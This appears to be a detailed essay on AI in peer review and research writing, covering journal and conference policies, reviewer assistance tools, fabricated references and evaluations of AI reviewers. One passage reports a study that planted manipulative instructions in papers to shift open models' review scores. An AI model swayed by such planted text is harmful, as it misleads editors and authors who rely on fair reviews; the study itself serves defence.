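If an LLM points out a sign error in an equation, a reviewer might redo the algebra, confirm that the main result fails, and lower her score from 7 to 3. Her verdict depends on the tool, but she has evaluated the error herself, as she would have if a colleague had spotted it. Another reviewer might paste in the LLM's "reject" for a hopeless paper without opening the PDF. He hasn't evaluated the paper, even though he would have rejected it without the tool.

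A better rule would allow AI to influence the verdict only through points that the reviewer had checked. Reviewers could change a score because of a sign error that the LLM pointed out and they confirmed, but they could not raise it from 5 to 7 just because the LLM suggested 7.

The test is hard to apply to a single review because nobody can observe what the reviewer would have written without AI. It works better for groups. ICML allows its program chairs to randomly assign some reviewers to a strict or a permissive AI policy, compare the two groups' scores, and compensate for systematic differences. A gap would show that access to AI shifts verdicts on average, but not which reviewers it influenced.

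### By answerability

The last test is whether the reviewer could defend every claim in the review without the LLM, for instance if a senior committee member phoned to ask about it. This test comes closest to the definition of expert judgement. One person interviewed by Chakravorti and colleagues had received a review that the reviewer could not have defended. It recommended rejection and described a family-studies paper as being about children with ADHD, which the paper never mentioned. The interviewee suspected that an AI tool had made this up.

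"Without the LLM" should be read as allowing the reviewer to consult the paper, since hardly any reviewer could defend a whole report from memory. More seriously, the test covers only what the review contains. A reviewer could let an LLM choose all the issues, study them until she could defend each one, and never notice a flaw that the LLM had missed.

The table applies the four tests to her requests.

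| Request | Task | Order | Dependence | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a proof step | Assistance | Assistance, if she decides afterwards whether the step holds | Substitution, if she takes the LLM's word that it holds | Assistance, if she can work through the step herself |
| List weaknesses | Substitution | Assistance, if she has already written her own list | Substitution for any item she adopts unchecked | Assistance for the items she can defend |
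| Draft a review from notes | Assistance, if the notes contain the reasons | Assistance, if the notes record her judgement | Assistance with the verdict, but the reasons may come from the LLM | Substitution for any added claim she cannot defend |
| Suggest a score | Substitution | Assistance, if she has already fixed her own | Substitution, if she moves towards it without a new reason | Hard to tell, because neighbouring scores are often equally defensible |

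The task test is the most usable rule, but answerability is a better guide to whether a person did the reviewing. Answerability works best together with the order test, because a reviewer who first wrote her own list of weaknesses has at least looked for some.

### Six sets of rules for reviewers

ICML has two concurrent policies in 2026, a strict Policy A and a permissive Policy B. Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, last updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) in June. In a November editorial, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out the rules for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight*. Sansing's *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (2026) explains the October policy of PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, which are papers that authors have already made public.

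NIH's ban on the use of generative AI by grant reviewers dates from June 2023, when the agency issued *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*. NIH repeated the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, a legal commentary on federal guidance from August 2026, still presents it as current.

| | Put the manuscript into a private tool | Have a passage explained | List weaknesses or suggest a score | Draft the review from notes | Polish the wording |
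|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Policy A | No | No | No | No | No, apart from ordinary spelling and grammar checkers |
| ICML, Policy B | Yes | Yes | No | Not the full review | Yes |
| Elsevier | No | Only without manuscript content | No | Unclear | Yes, without manuscript content |
| JCI | No | No | No | No | No |
| PREreview | Not a whole preprint to obtain a review | No specific rule | Must declare | Must declare | Yes, but must declare if it covers the whole review |
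| NIH | No | No | No | No | Not in an online tool |

ICML's Policy B limits reviewers' use of LLMs mainly by task. Reviewers may ask an LLM to find related work and explain background concepts, but not to provide an outline, suggest questions for the authors, or even summarize the paper.

ICML adopted two policies because its community was split. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two anonymous surveys of past reviewers, both run in November 2025. The first went to 1,100 people and drew 150 replies. Several respondents asked why the organisers were not considering a complete ban, so a second survey offered that option to another 500 people and drew 74 replies. About 40% strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, while about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. When asked as authors, about half said they would require a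 ban for their own papers.

With 74 replies, the sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way, and the people who answered may differ from the roughly 85% who didn't. The results show that opinion was divided, but not much more.

In the surveys, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM to polish their own text, and about 40% said that going without writing help would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing. ICML therefore allowed polishing, although this rules out some tools for detecting violations. Summarising was the next most common use after polishing, background questions and literature searches, but the organisers thought it went against their aim of keeping human assessment central.

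Authors then decide whether their paper requires Policy A or allows Policy B. Reviewers who prefer A get A, while those who prefer B may get either. Anyone who requires A for their own paper must be willing to review under it, so authors cannot ask others for a restraint they would not accept themselves.

Elsevier lets reviewers use a private AI tool, one that does not keep, share or learn from what they enter, to improve the language and structure of a report. Under the policy's FAQ, however, they must not enter the manuscript or "any information from" it. Panda (2026) repeats this condition in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, which gives guidance to Elsevier reviewers. A useful report is full of information from the manuscript, such as which effect disappears in which experiment. Read strictly, the policy therefore lets reviewers use the tool for little beyond general remarks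 and sentences with the details removed.

PREreview relies on disclosure. When a reviewer declares AI use, the site labels the review near the top, puts it in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Reviewers do not have to declare occasional help with a few sentences, because PREreview worries that readers would hold such declarations against people not writing in their first language. The wording is not entirely consistent. Sansing tells reviewers never to give an AI model an entire preprint and ask for a review, but also lists asking for a review "in any way whatsoever" among the uses they must declare, and adds that using AI does not necessarily violate the code of conduct.

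### Which rules would survive a private model

The confidentiality argument is short:

1. Reviewers may not share a manuscript or application with anyone who has no official part in the review.
2. Entering it into an AI tool shares it with the company that runs the tool.
3. Therefore reviewers may not enter it into an AI tool.

Confidentiality is a strong argument against public chatbots. The University of Oxford's *Policy for using Generative AI in Research* warns that data in a cloud-hosted service is accessible to the provider and potentially to others. Jackson and colleagues cite two recent disputes in which researchers alleged that their work had contributed to discoveries announced by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies deny it, but the suspicion could make authors less willing to submit unpublished ideas.

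Enterprise contracts weaken the second premise, and a model that runs entirely on the reviewer's own laptop removes it. NIH's own reviewers could have noticed this early on. Hall (2024) reports the NIH ban on a slide in *Understanding the role of AI in Peer Review* and adds in a footnote that some generative models work offline and do not violate confidentiality.

NIH's notice bars reviewers from uploading application content to online tools, a clause that does not cover models run locally. Another clause prohibits using LLMs "for analyzing and formulating peer review critiques", wherever the software runs. NIH justifies the whole prohibition on grounds of confidentiality, which is a weaker reason to ban local models. In 2023 a correspondent of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Should the NIH allow AI for peer review?*, called this justification bizarre, since there were legitimate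 arguments against AI reviewing that NIH had not used.

The criticism fits the notice better than the accompanying blog post, where NIH also argued that it picks reviewers for their individual expertise and opinion, and that AI output would homogenise the originality it values. That argument applies equally to a model run on a laptop and to a public chatbot. Still, relying on confidentiality had a practical advantage, because treating AI use as a form of sharing allowed NIH to apply penalties it already had. Reviewers already signed a confidentiality certification under penalty of perjury, and NIH can respond to a breach by ending their service or seeking their debarment across government.

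The US National Science Foundation has a narrower rule. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, it prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to non-approved AI tools. A reviewer could use an approved private tool for any task without breaking that rule.

Most of Elsevier's stated reasons for banning uploads would not apply to local models, because the company objects to private tools on the grounds that they still involve a third party. Elsevier already provides editors with private AI tools inside its own systems for tasks such as finding reviewers, and it is working on AI support for reviewers there too. Its requirement that the assessment remain the reviewer's own does not depend on privacy, so it would still apply.

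Jackson and colleagues suggest that the confidentiality argument extends to local models, because a manuscript could influence what the tool produces when the reviewer later uses it for her own research. This seems right for a tool that stores past conversations or is retrained on them. Otherwise, a local model keeps nothing from a prompt once the session ends. Their stronger point is that a journal cannot verify which kind of model a reviewer used, though this also means the journal cannot verify compliance with a total ban.

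Their weightiest reason has nothing to do with privacy. The editors want a particular expert's opinion, based on firsthand experience, and if they wanted an AI review they could generate one themselves. PREreview makes the same point about authors. Its policy would change least of all with local models. The preprints are public, so secrecy was never at issue, and the main aim is to let readers know who wrote the review. (PREreview also objects to models training on authors' text without consent, a worry that would largely disappear with a local model.)

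ICML's Policy B separates confidentiality from the need for human judgement. One clause requires tools that don't train on submissions and that limit how long they keep data, while others list the judgements no tool may make. The option of Policy A adds a third ground for restricting AI, the author's consent, which applies even if no data could leak.

If confidentiality were the only rule, our reviewer could not paste a proof step into a cloud tool to have it explained, even though that might well improve her review, but she could let an offline model write the whole report. A body that wants human judgement in its reviews has to require it separately.

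### What researchers say they accept

Chakravorti and colleagues also analysed 448 social media posts about AI in peer review, split almost evenly between LinkedIn, Reddit and X. In 97 of them (21.7%), people explicitly distinguished acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. They commonly accepted help with grammar, clarity and organising feedback, and rejected AI judgements on novelty, contribution, correctness and acceptance. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees made similar distinctions.

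The interviewees' reasons were partly about LLMs' mistakes and partly about professional duty. They expected reviewers to stand behind an evaluation and accept responsibility for its consequences. The evidence is fairly limited because the posts came from keyword searches and do not represent researchers in general, and 14 interviews can show the range of views among organisers but not how common each one is.

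The agreement also weakens on particular tasks. Many posts treated summarising a paper as acceptable support, but ICML forbids this even under Policy B. Interviewees accepted help with structuring a review, but ICML bans AI outlines and PREreview wants reviewers to declare them. One interviewee, an AI researcher, thought a conference with only two human reviewers for a paper could use an AI system as the third, "not for ratings, but at least to provide comments". Commenting on a paper's merits is evaluation by any ordinary standard, so this researcher drew the line at scores and decisions, roughly where AAAI drew it when it published AI reviews without either.

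Nine of the 14 said clear, enforceable policies were missing. Some thought institutions left the rules vague on purpose, because the technology keeps changing or because nobody wanted the blame for a wrong decision. That leaves reviewers to work out the boundary for themselves.

### Systems that expand a human judgement

Some researchers have tried to build the boundary into the software. ReviewWriter, a tool that Chakravorti and colleagues mention, gives reviewers nudges and instructions as they write but does not let them upload a paper and get a review back. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) gives the model a larger role. The reviewer supplies a claim with at least a topic and a stance, such as "The novelty of this paper is good." The system, which has access to the paper, expands the claim into one or more possible review comments with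 supporting evidence.

The reviewer then checks whether each comment addresses the intended point at the intended level of detail. Next, the reviewer checks whether the evidence is real and sufficient and whether the reasoning supports the claim. If something is wrong, the reviewer can ask for different evidence, clarify the claim or reject the comment.

Six people tried a prototype on 14 papers. Across 81 interactions, they accepted the generated comment immediately in 72.8%, accepted it after refinement in 11.1% and rejected it in 16.1%. Their inputs averaged 17.5 words. They rated their preference for this method over writing from scratch at 5.92 on a seven-point scale, and reported feeling responsible for the final review because the claims were their own.

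Offering several comments makes it likelier that one will match what the reviewer meant, but participants found that it took more mental effort. Lu and colleagues therefore tested conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing how many options to show. The system gives each candidate comment *c* for an input *x* a score *S*(*x*, *c*), where lower means a better expected match. It then uses past cases to find a threshold τ such that the comment the reviewer chose scored τ or less in, say, 90% of them. For a new input it shows

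all candidates *c* with *S*(*x*, *c*) ≤ τ.

The reviewer may see only one comment when the scores clearly favour it, and sees more when several score well. If new cases resemble the old ones, the comments shown should include the one the reviewer would choose about 90% of the time. This guarantee covers only reviewers' choices, so the comments shown may still be false.

Lu and colleagues also ran simulations with open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025. They planted instructions meant to manipulate the model and measured how much these changed the average error in its overall scores. Across ten models, the error changed by 70% when the model reviewed alone and by 34% when it expanded on a reviewer's judgement. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since a model that has been given the reviewer's stance has less room to change it.

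Judgement-grounded expansion does well on the order test because the reviewer commits to a claim before seeing any output, and the verdict depends on the tool much less than in a fully automatic review. But in 45.7% of the inputs, the reviewer gave only a topic and a stance, and the model had to supply all the supporting reasons. It will also look for support when the reviewer's claim is wrong. The framework explicitly allows evidence the reviewer would not have used, as long as it is sufficient.

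A review produced this way may give authors reasons that did not lead to the verdict. This is also a standard objection to LLM marks, although here a person supplied the verdict. The high acceptance rate doesn't show whether this happens, since reviewers might accept comments because they are good or because they agree with the verdict. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves open questions of authorship, disclosure and responsibility, and may suit inexperienced reviewers less well.

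A stricter version could require the reviewer to name the result, table or passage behind a claim before the model expands it. Participants already pointed to a specific part of the paper in 34.5% of their inputs. Requiring this every time would lose some of the speed they liked, but the model would then expand the reviewer's reason as well as their verdict.

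## What authors may delegate in research writing

Authors have far more freedom to use AI than reviewers do. The JCI journals, which ban AI for reviewers, let authors use it for anything from experimental design to translation. Jackson and colleagues say there should be no "penalty" for this, as long as authors disclose which tools they used for which tasks and check the output. *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, an article in the science magazine Undark, reports that most publishers also allow AI for data analysis and language editing. Authors are therefore left to decide how much of the work to delegate.

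### Six parts of the work

Suppose a researcher has run a trial of text-message reminders for clinic appointments and now has to write it up.

She starts with a literature search, where AI seems to widen what people read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 246 million views and downloads on the preprint archive arXiv, comparing visitors from Bing and Google before and after Bing added a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often than the comparison predicted, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. However, LLMs that suggest references from memory seem to favour famous work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in which about 90% of the real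 papers it suggested were among the most-cited 10% in their field. Our researcher is therefore better off with a tool that searches, but she still has to open the papers and run an ordinary database search for trials the tool missed.

An LLM can raise objections to an argument and point out missing steps, but it can also write a confident case for a conclusion that the data barely support. If a study of appointment reminders finds a fall in missed appointments, but most of it came from one clinic, an LLM given only the overall result may write that reminders work. The author has to check each conclusion against the results and be ready to defend it without the LLM.

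An LLM can write the code for a researcher's statistical analysis in seconds. The code might run without errors and still drop every patient without a recorded phone number, and those patients may be the most likely to miss appointments. The researcher should read the code, count the patients left after each step and reproduce the main result another way. Generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it otherwise is a worse misuse, and NIH (2026) warns in a reminder that it could count as fabrication or falsification.

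When an LLM drafts a paper from notes, as when it drafts a review, it has to invent any reasoning the notes leave out. Mohammad Hosseini, an AI ethics researcher whom Undark interviewed, warns that some phrases may come verbatim from other people's work. Authors remain responsible for plagiarism in text the LLM wrote.

Editing is the least risky task to delegate, though a small change of wording can alter a claim, for example from "was associated with" to "led to". Comparing the two versions line by line catches such changes. The effects on readers are less obvious. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. They suggest this may make research harder for the public to follow.

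An LLM can put a reference list into a journal's format, but it may also add works that do not exist. The researcher has to confirm that each work exists and then read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Software can do much of the first check, but the second is harder to automate, and the large audits of reference lists have not attempted it.

### References to papers that do not exist

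Because an LLM produces likely text, it can easily combine a real surgeon's name, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 19.9% and 91.4% of LLM-generated references in experiments from 2023 to 2025 did not exist. Bard, an early Google chatbot, had the highest rate, while GPT-4 had a rate of 28.6% in the same test. Those models are old, and a current model that looks up its references should do better.

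Fabricated references have nevertheless become more common in published papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fake, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists. That case was unusual, because 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references.

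Zhao and colleagues searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references. Typing errors and gaps in the databases prevent some real references from matching, so the researchers used the failure rate before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If those trends continued through December, the four archives they studied gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

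Both audits show a steep rise in fabricated references, but their counts differ widely. Topaz's team found 4,046 in PubMed Central over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 there in August 2025 alone. This is probably partly because Topaz's team started from the identifier attached to each reference, so it could have missed fakes without one, and then applied several filters to remove false positives. Zhao and colleagues' method catches more, but it would also count any new kind of matching failure unrelated to AI. The first figure looks like a minimum, and the second is a statistical estimate that doesn't identify which references are fake.

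Conferences in computing show a similar increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports a rise from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

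Peer review catches few fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. The data come from GPTZero, which sells an AI-detection product, although its staff checked every case by hand. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

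Inexperienced authors are more likely to cite these phantom papers. On arXiv, last authors whose papers cited them had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors of comparable papers. The real people credited with writing the phantom papers tend to be prominent already, with 68.8% more publications than authors in a matched sample of genuine references.

Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise in reference errors to mid-2024, well after researchers began using LLMs for writing. They suggest that newer tools, which search the web and compile references automatically, may be the cause. If so, newer tools could make mistakes less often while the total still grew, because authors would be letting software choose many more of their references.

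### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Publishers refuse to list AI systems as authors mainly because somebody must answer for errors such as fabricated references. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work a condition of authorship, and a chatbot can't take that responsibility. *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

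The accountability argument is stronger in research writing than in marking. An exam board could answer for a model's marks, but a journal is less able to answer for a paper because it did not run the experiment and often cannot tell what happened in the laboratory. Human co-authors can't always vouch for each other's statistics, but an editor can question them and their employers can investigate.

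The rule settles who is responsible for a paper, but it doesn't limit how much of the paper AI may write. A researcher could have an LLM draft everything, review and edit the draft carefully, disclose the LLM's role and sign the paper without breaking ICMJE's rules on AI. How much her signature means would then depend on how well she could defend the paper.

Disclosure is supposed to help readers judge this. ICMJE wants authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the relevant section of the paper. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of the guidance ICMJE (2026) added in January, asks them to name the tool and its purpose. Failure to disclose can count as misconduct in some circumstances. Undark reports that the publisher PLOS also requires authors to explain how they checked the output and which parts of the work it affected.

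The threshold for disclosure can be very low. The JCI journals now require a statement in every published manuscript, and Jackson and colleagues disclose at the end of their own editorial that one of them used Google searches, "which provide AI overviews". Readers will not learn much from such statements if almost every paper has one. The PLOS questions are more useful because having to explain how she checked the output may make an author realise that she hasn't checked it.

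### How NIH limits AI-written applications

Since the receipt date of 25 September 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", or that contain sections it has, because it does not regard them as the applicants' original ideas. Applicants may use AI for limited tasks that reduce paperwork. NIH repeated the rule in a May 2026 reminder, which also mentions polishing text as a possible use.

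If NIH detects AI use after making an award, its notice allows it to refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases. NIH can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. Universities have added their own checks. According to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, lead researchers at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that AI did not substantially develop any section.

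The 2026 reminder gives no threshold for "substantially". Its reasoning also has a problem, because an investigator who worked out every aim and experiment herself might still break the rule by having an LLM turn twenty pages of notes into prose. A reviewer who saw only the finished text could hardly tell her application from one that an LLM invented.

NIH also accepts no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, partly because some had been submitting very large numbers that AI may have helped to write. This limit is much easier to enforce because it only requires counting applications. In 2024, 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six, so the cap prevents extreme cases without restricting ordinary AI use.

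### How many papers show signs of AI

Because authors don't consistently disclose AI use, researchers estimate it from the text itself. The best-known early estimate came from Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, who searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words such as "delves" that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, Undark reports.

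That figure was a lower bound, and the true share was probably much higher. Kobak and two colleagues have since improved the method. Suppose that authors used AI on a share β of all papers. Some marker word appears in a share *h* of the papers written without AI and a share *a* of those written with it. Across all papers, the word then appears in a share

*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*a*.

The researchers can observe *q*, and they estimate *h* by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. They cannot observe *a*, but it can't be more than 1, which gives

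β ≥ (*q* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against the 33% predicted by the earlier trend. The older method would have reported the gap of 17 percentage points as the lower bound on the share of AI-assisted papers. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67, the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word, raises that bound to 25%. The new method then searches for any word from a large set. Once nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, *a* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the real share.

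In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers showed signs of AI in 2024. By December 2025 the figures were 68% and 89%. They analysed about 1.2 million open-access papers, and in simulations their method recovered the true share to within two percentage points.

The 89% figure includes papers in which an LLM polished only a single paragraph, so it does not mean that AI wrote nine papers in ten. In random excerpts of 255 words, the researchers found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 67% of those from abstracts, but only 32% of those from methods sections. Authors apparently delegate more of the interpretation than of the technical description, though methods sections may simply need less polishing.

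The weak point is the estimate of how people would write now if LLMs did not exist. Researchers who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, while others may avoid "delves" because it looks suspicious. The simulations can't test for this. But a survey by the publisher Wiley, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, found in mid-2025 that over 70% of respondents used LLMs to help with writing, so the new estimate is at least plausible. Older figures were still circulating in December 2025, when *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared studies of the earlier kind and put the share for 2024 at around 10%.

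Estimates of how much text AI has generated are lower. For computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) puts AI-generated content at 28.2% in review articles, which summarise a field, and 18.9% in other papers. A commercial detector flagged 43.3% of the review articles and 23.3% of the other papers.

### More papers and less informative prose

Kusumegi and colleagues studied how researchers' output changes when they start using LLMs. They analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted. Adopters then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on the biology archive bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar researchers who had not adopted LLMs.

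These figures may overstate the tools' effect. A researcher might start using an LLM because she has more papers to write. Writing more also gives the detector more abstracts to flag, so her "adoption" is more likely to be recorded when she is productive. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. Their data also end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, so current tools could have a larger or different effect.

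Their other main finding is that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and counted a preprint as published if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Publication by that date is a crude measure of quality, particularly for a preprint posted that spring. But the reversal also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. A plausible explanation is that sophisticated prose used to take skill and time, which careful researchers were more likely to have. Now that anyone can produce it in a minute, editors are losing a quick way to sort submissions just as the number of submissions rises. That method was never very fair, because it favoured people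 who grew up speaking English. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the reputations of researchers and their universities, which would be no fairer.

### Writing as thinking, and writing in a second language

Many researchers work out what they think by writing. When they struggle to get a sentence right, they often discover a gap in the argument. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that authors who delegate the writing and only proofread the result may reflect less and let sloppier arguments through. They support this warning with other scholars' arguments, as their own word counts cannot show whether it is true.

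The benefit to people who write in a second language is easier to see. Holzwarth and colleagues find signs of AI in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where English is not the majority language and 37% of those from countries where it is. By country, the estimates run from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and affiliations as a rough guide to authors' first language. They estimate that, depending on the archive, output rose by 43.0% to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7% to 46.2% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

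These two considerations conflict less than they seem to. A Korean chemist who has written her whole argument in Korean has already done the thinking, and an LLM that translates it saves her weeks of work on English. If she gives the LLM only a table of results and asks for a discussion section, she loses the chance to find gaps in her argument, as a native speaker would. Whether an author works out the argument before using an LLM therefore matters more than the author's language. Translation can still expose a vague claim, because it requires choosing between English words with different meanings, so she should make those choices herself.

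### Reviewers who refuse AI-written papers

Some reviewers have decided not to spend time on papers that AI seems to have written. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) invite colleagues to decline a review if the paper's prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated.

Reviewers normally assume that authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them. Hullman and Siddiq argue that heavily AI-generated prose gives reviewers less reason to believe this. Reviewers volunteer their scarce time, so they may reserve it for papers where the authors' involvement is less in doubt. Hullman and Siddiq do not oppose AI in scientific writing, and they don't want anyone to accept or reject a paper on the evidence of AI text alone. They concede that this evidence is imperfect and is not a long-term solution. They want to push journals and conferences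 to find better assurance of authors' accountability before sending papers out for review.

The most serious objection is that prose says little about who did the thinking. The Korean chemist's translated paper might look entirely AI-generated even though she worked out every claim in it. If reviewers act on appearances, authors like her will probably bear more of the cost, given how much more common signs of AI are outside English-speaking countries. (Those figures count light editing too, so they do not show how many papers would look "predominantly" AI-written.)

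Reviewers may also have poor evidence for deciding whether to review a paper. An invitation often includes little more than the title and abstract, and the abstract is one of the places where authors use AI most. A reviewer who declines because the abstract seems AI-written could be turning down a paper whose methods and results the authors wrote themselves.

The commitment also gives authors a reason to hide AI use if they expect reviewers to decline the paper, even though journals such as the JCI promise not to penalise authors for admitting it. When a careful reviewer declines, the editor asks someone else, who may be less expert or less sceptical.

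Hullman and Siddiq could fairly answer that nobody is entitled to a volunteer's time, and that editors who struggle to find reviewers will have to change something. This is hard to fault as a personal choice, but it is a weak way of sorting papers, and the commitment itself requires a better one. Automated checks of reference lists before review, which Topaz's team recommends, would be an easy start. Invented papers in a list would show that nobody had checked it, although finding none wouldn't prove that the authors had thought about their argument.

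## How well AI reviews research papers

A test of AI reviewing can measure whether people find the reviews useful, whether the reviews catch errors, whether the scores reflect the quality of the papers, and whether the reviews change what a journal or conference accepts. Results differ a lot between these measures. Specialists often rate criticisms by recent models as highly as those of a good human reviewer, but AI scores are a poor guide to which papers deserve acceptance. Hardly any tests have measured whether AI reviews affect decisions.

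### Criticisms that scientists judged one by one

The most detailed test of usefulness is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from three AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025. The AI reviewers could open the original manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web outside the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms of a paper.

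The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers' authors. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well evidenced. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

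| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models were about level with the best human. Between 14% and 18% of each model's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human's. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers, while the other two models did so on just over 30%.

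The design probably favours the AI reviewers somewhat. A limit of five criticisms gives a reviewer good reason to leave out trivial points, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter standard for AI. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points, and one had 72. The models gained most of their lead on significance, where the scientists agreed least. Two scientists rating the same criticism gave it the same significance only 59.9% of the time. All the papers had appeared by October 2025, so the models' training data could have included the published versions, or even the human reviews. Every paper was eventually published in a prestigious journal, so the study provides little evidence of how AI reviewers treat weak papers.

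### What AI reviewers notice and what they misjudge

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that they carry out checks that people skip. One of the 82 papers used neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons in solids. GPT-5.2 compared the paper's central formula with the authors' code and found that readers could not tell which of two versions of the method the authors had run. None of the paper's other reviewers had noticed this. The scientist who assessed the criticism was impressed and admitted that they do not regularly read code because it takes so long.

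Of the scientists' 132 comments on the AI reviewers' strengths, 45 praised their checks of statistics and methods and 28 praised their inspection of code. About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same share as for the criticisms that humans also made. AI reviewers therefore seem to find many real problems that human reviewers miss, though these criticisms were slightly less likely to be highly significant than the ones humans also made (57.6% against 63.5%).

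The scientists also made 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not releasing enough detail about its simulations for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The model was right that the details were missing but misjudged how much this mattered, though the request would have been reasonable in many other fields. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

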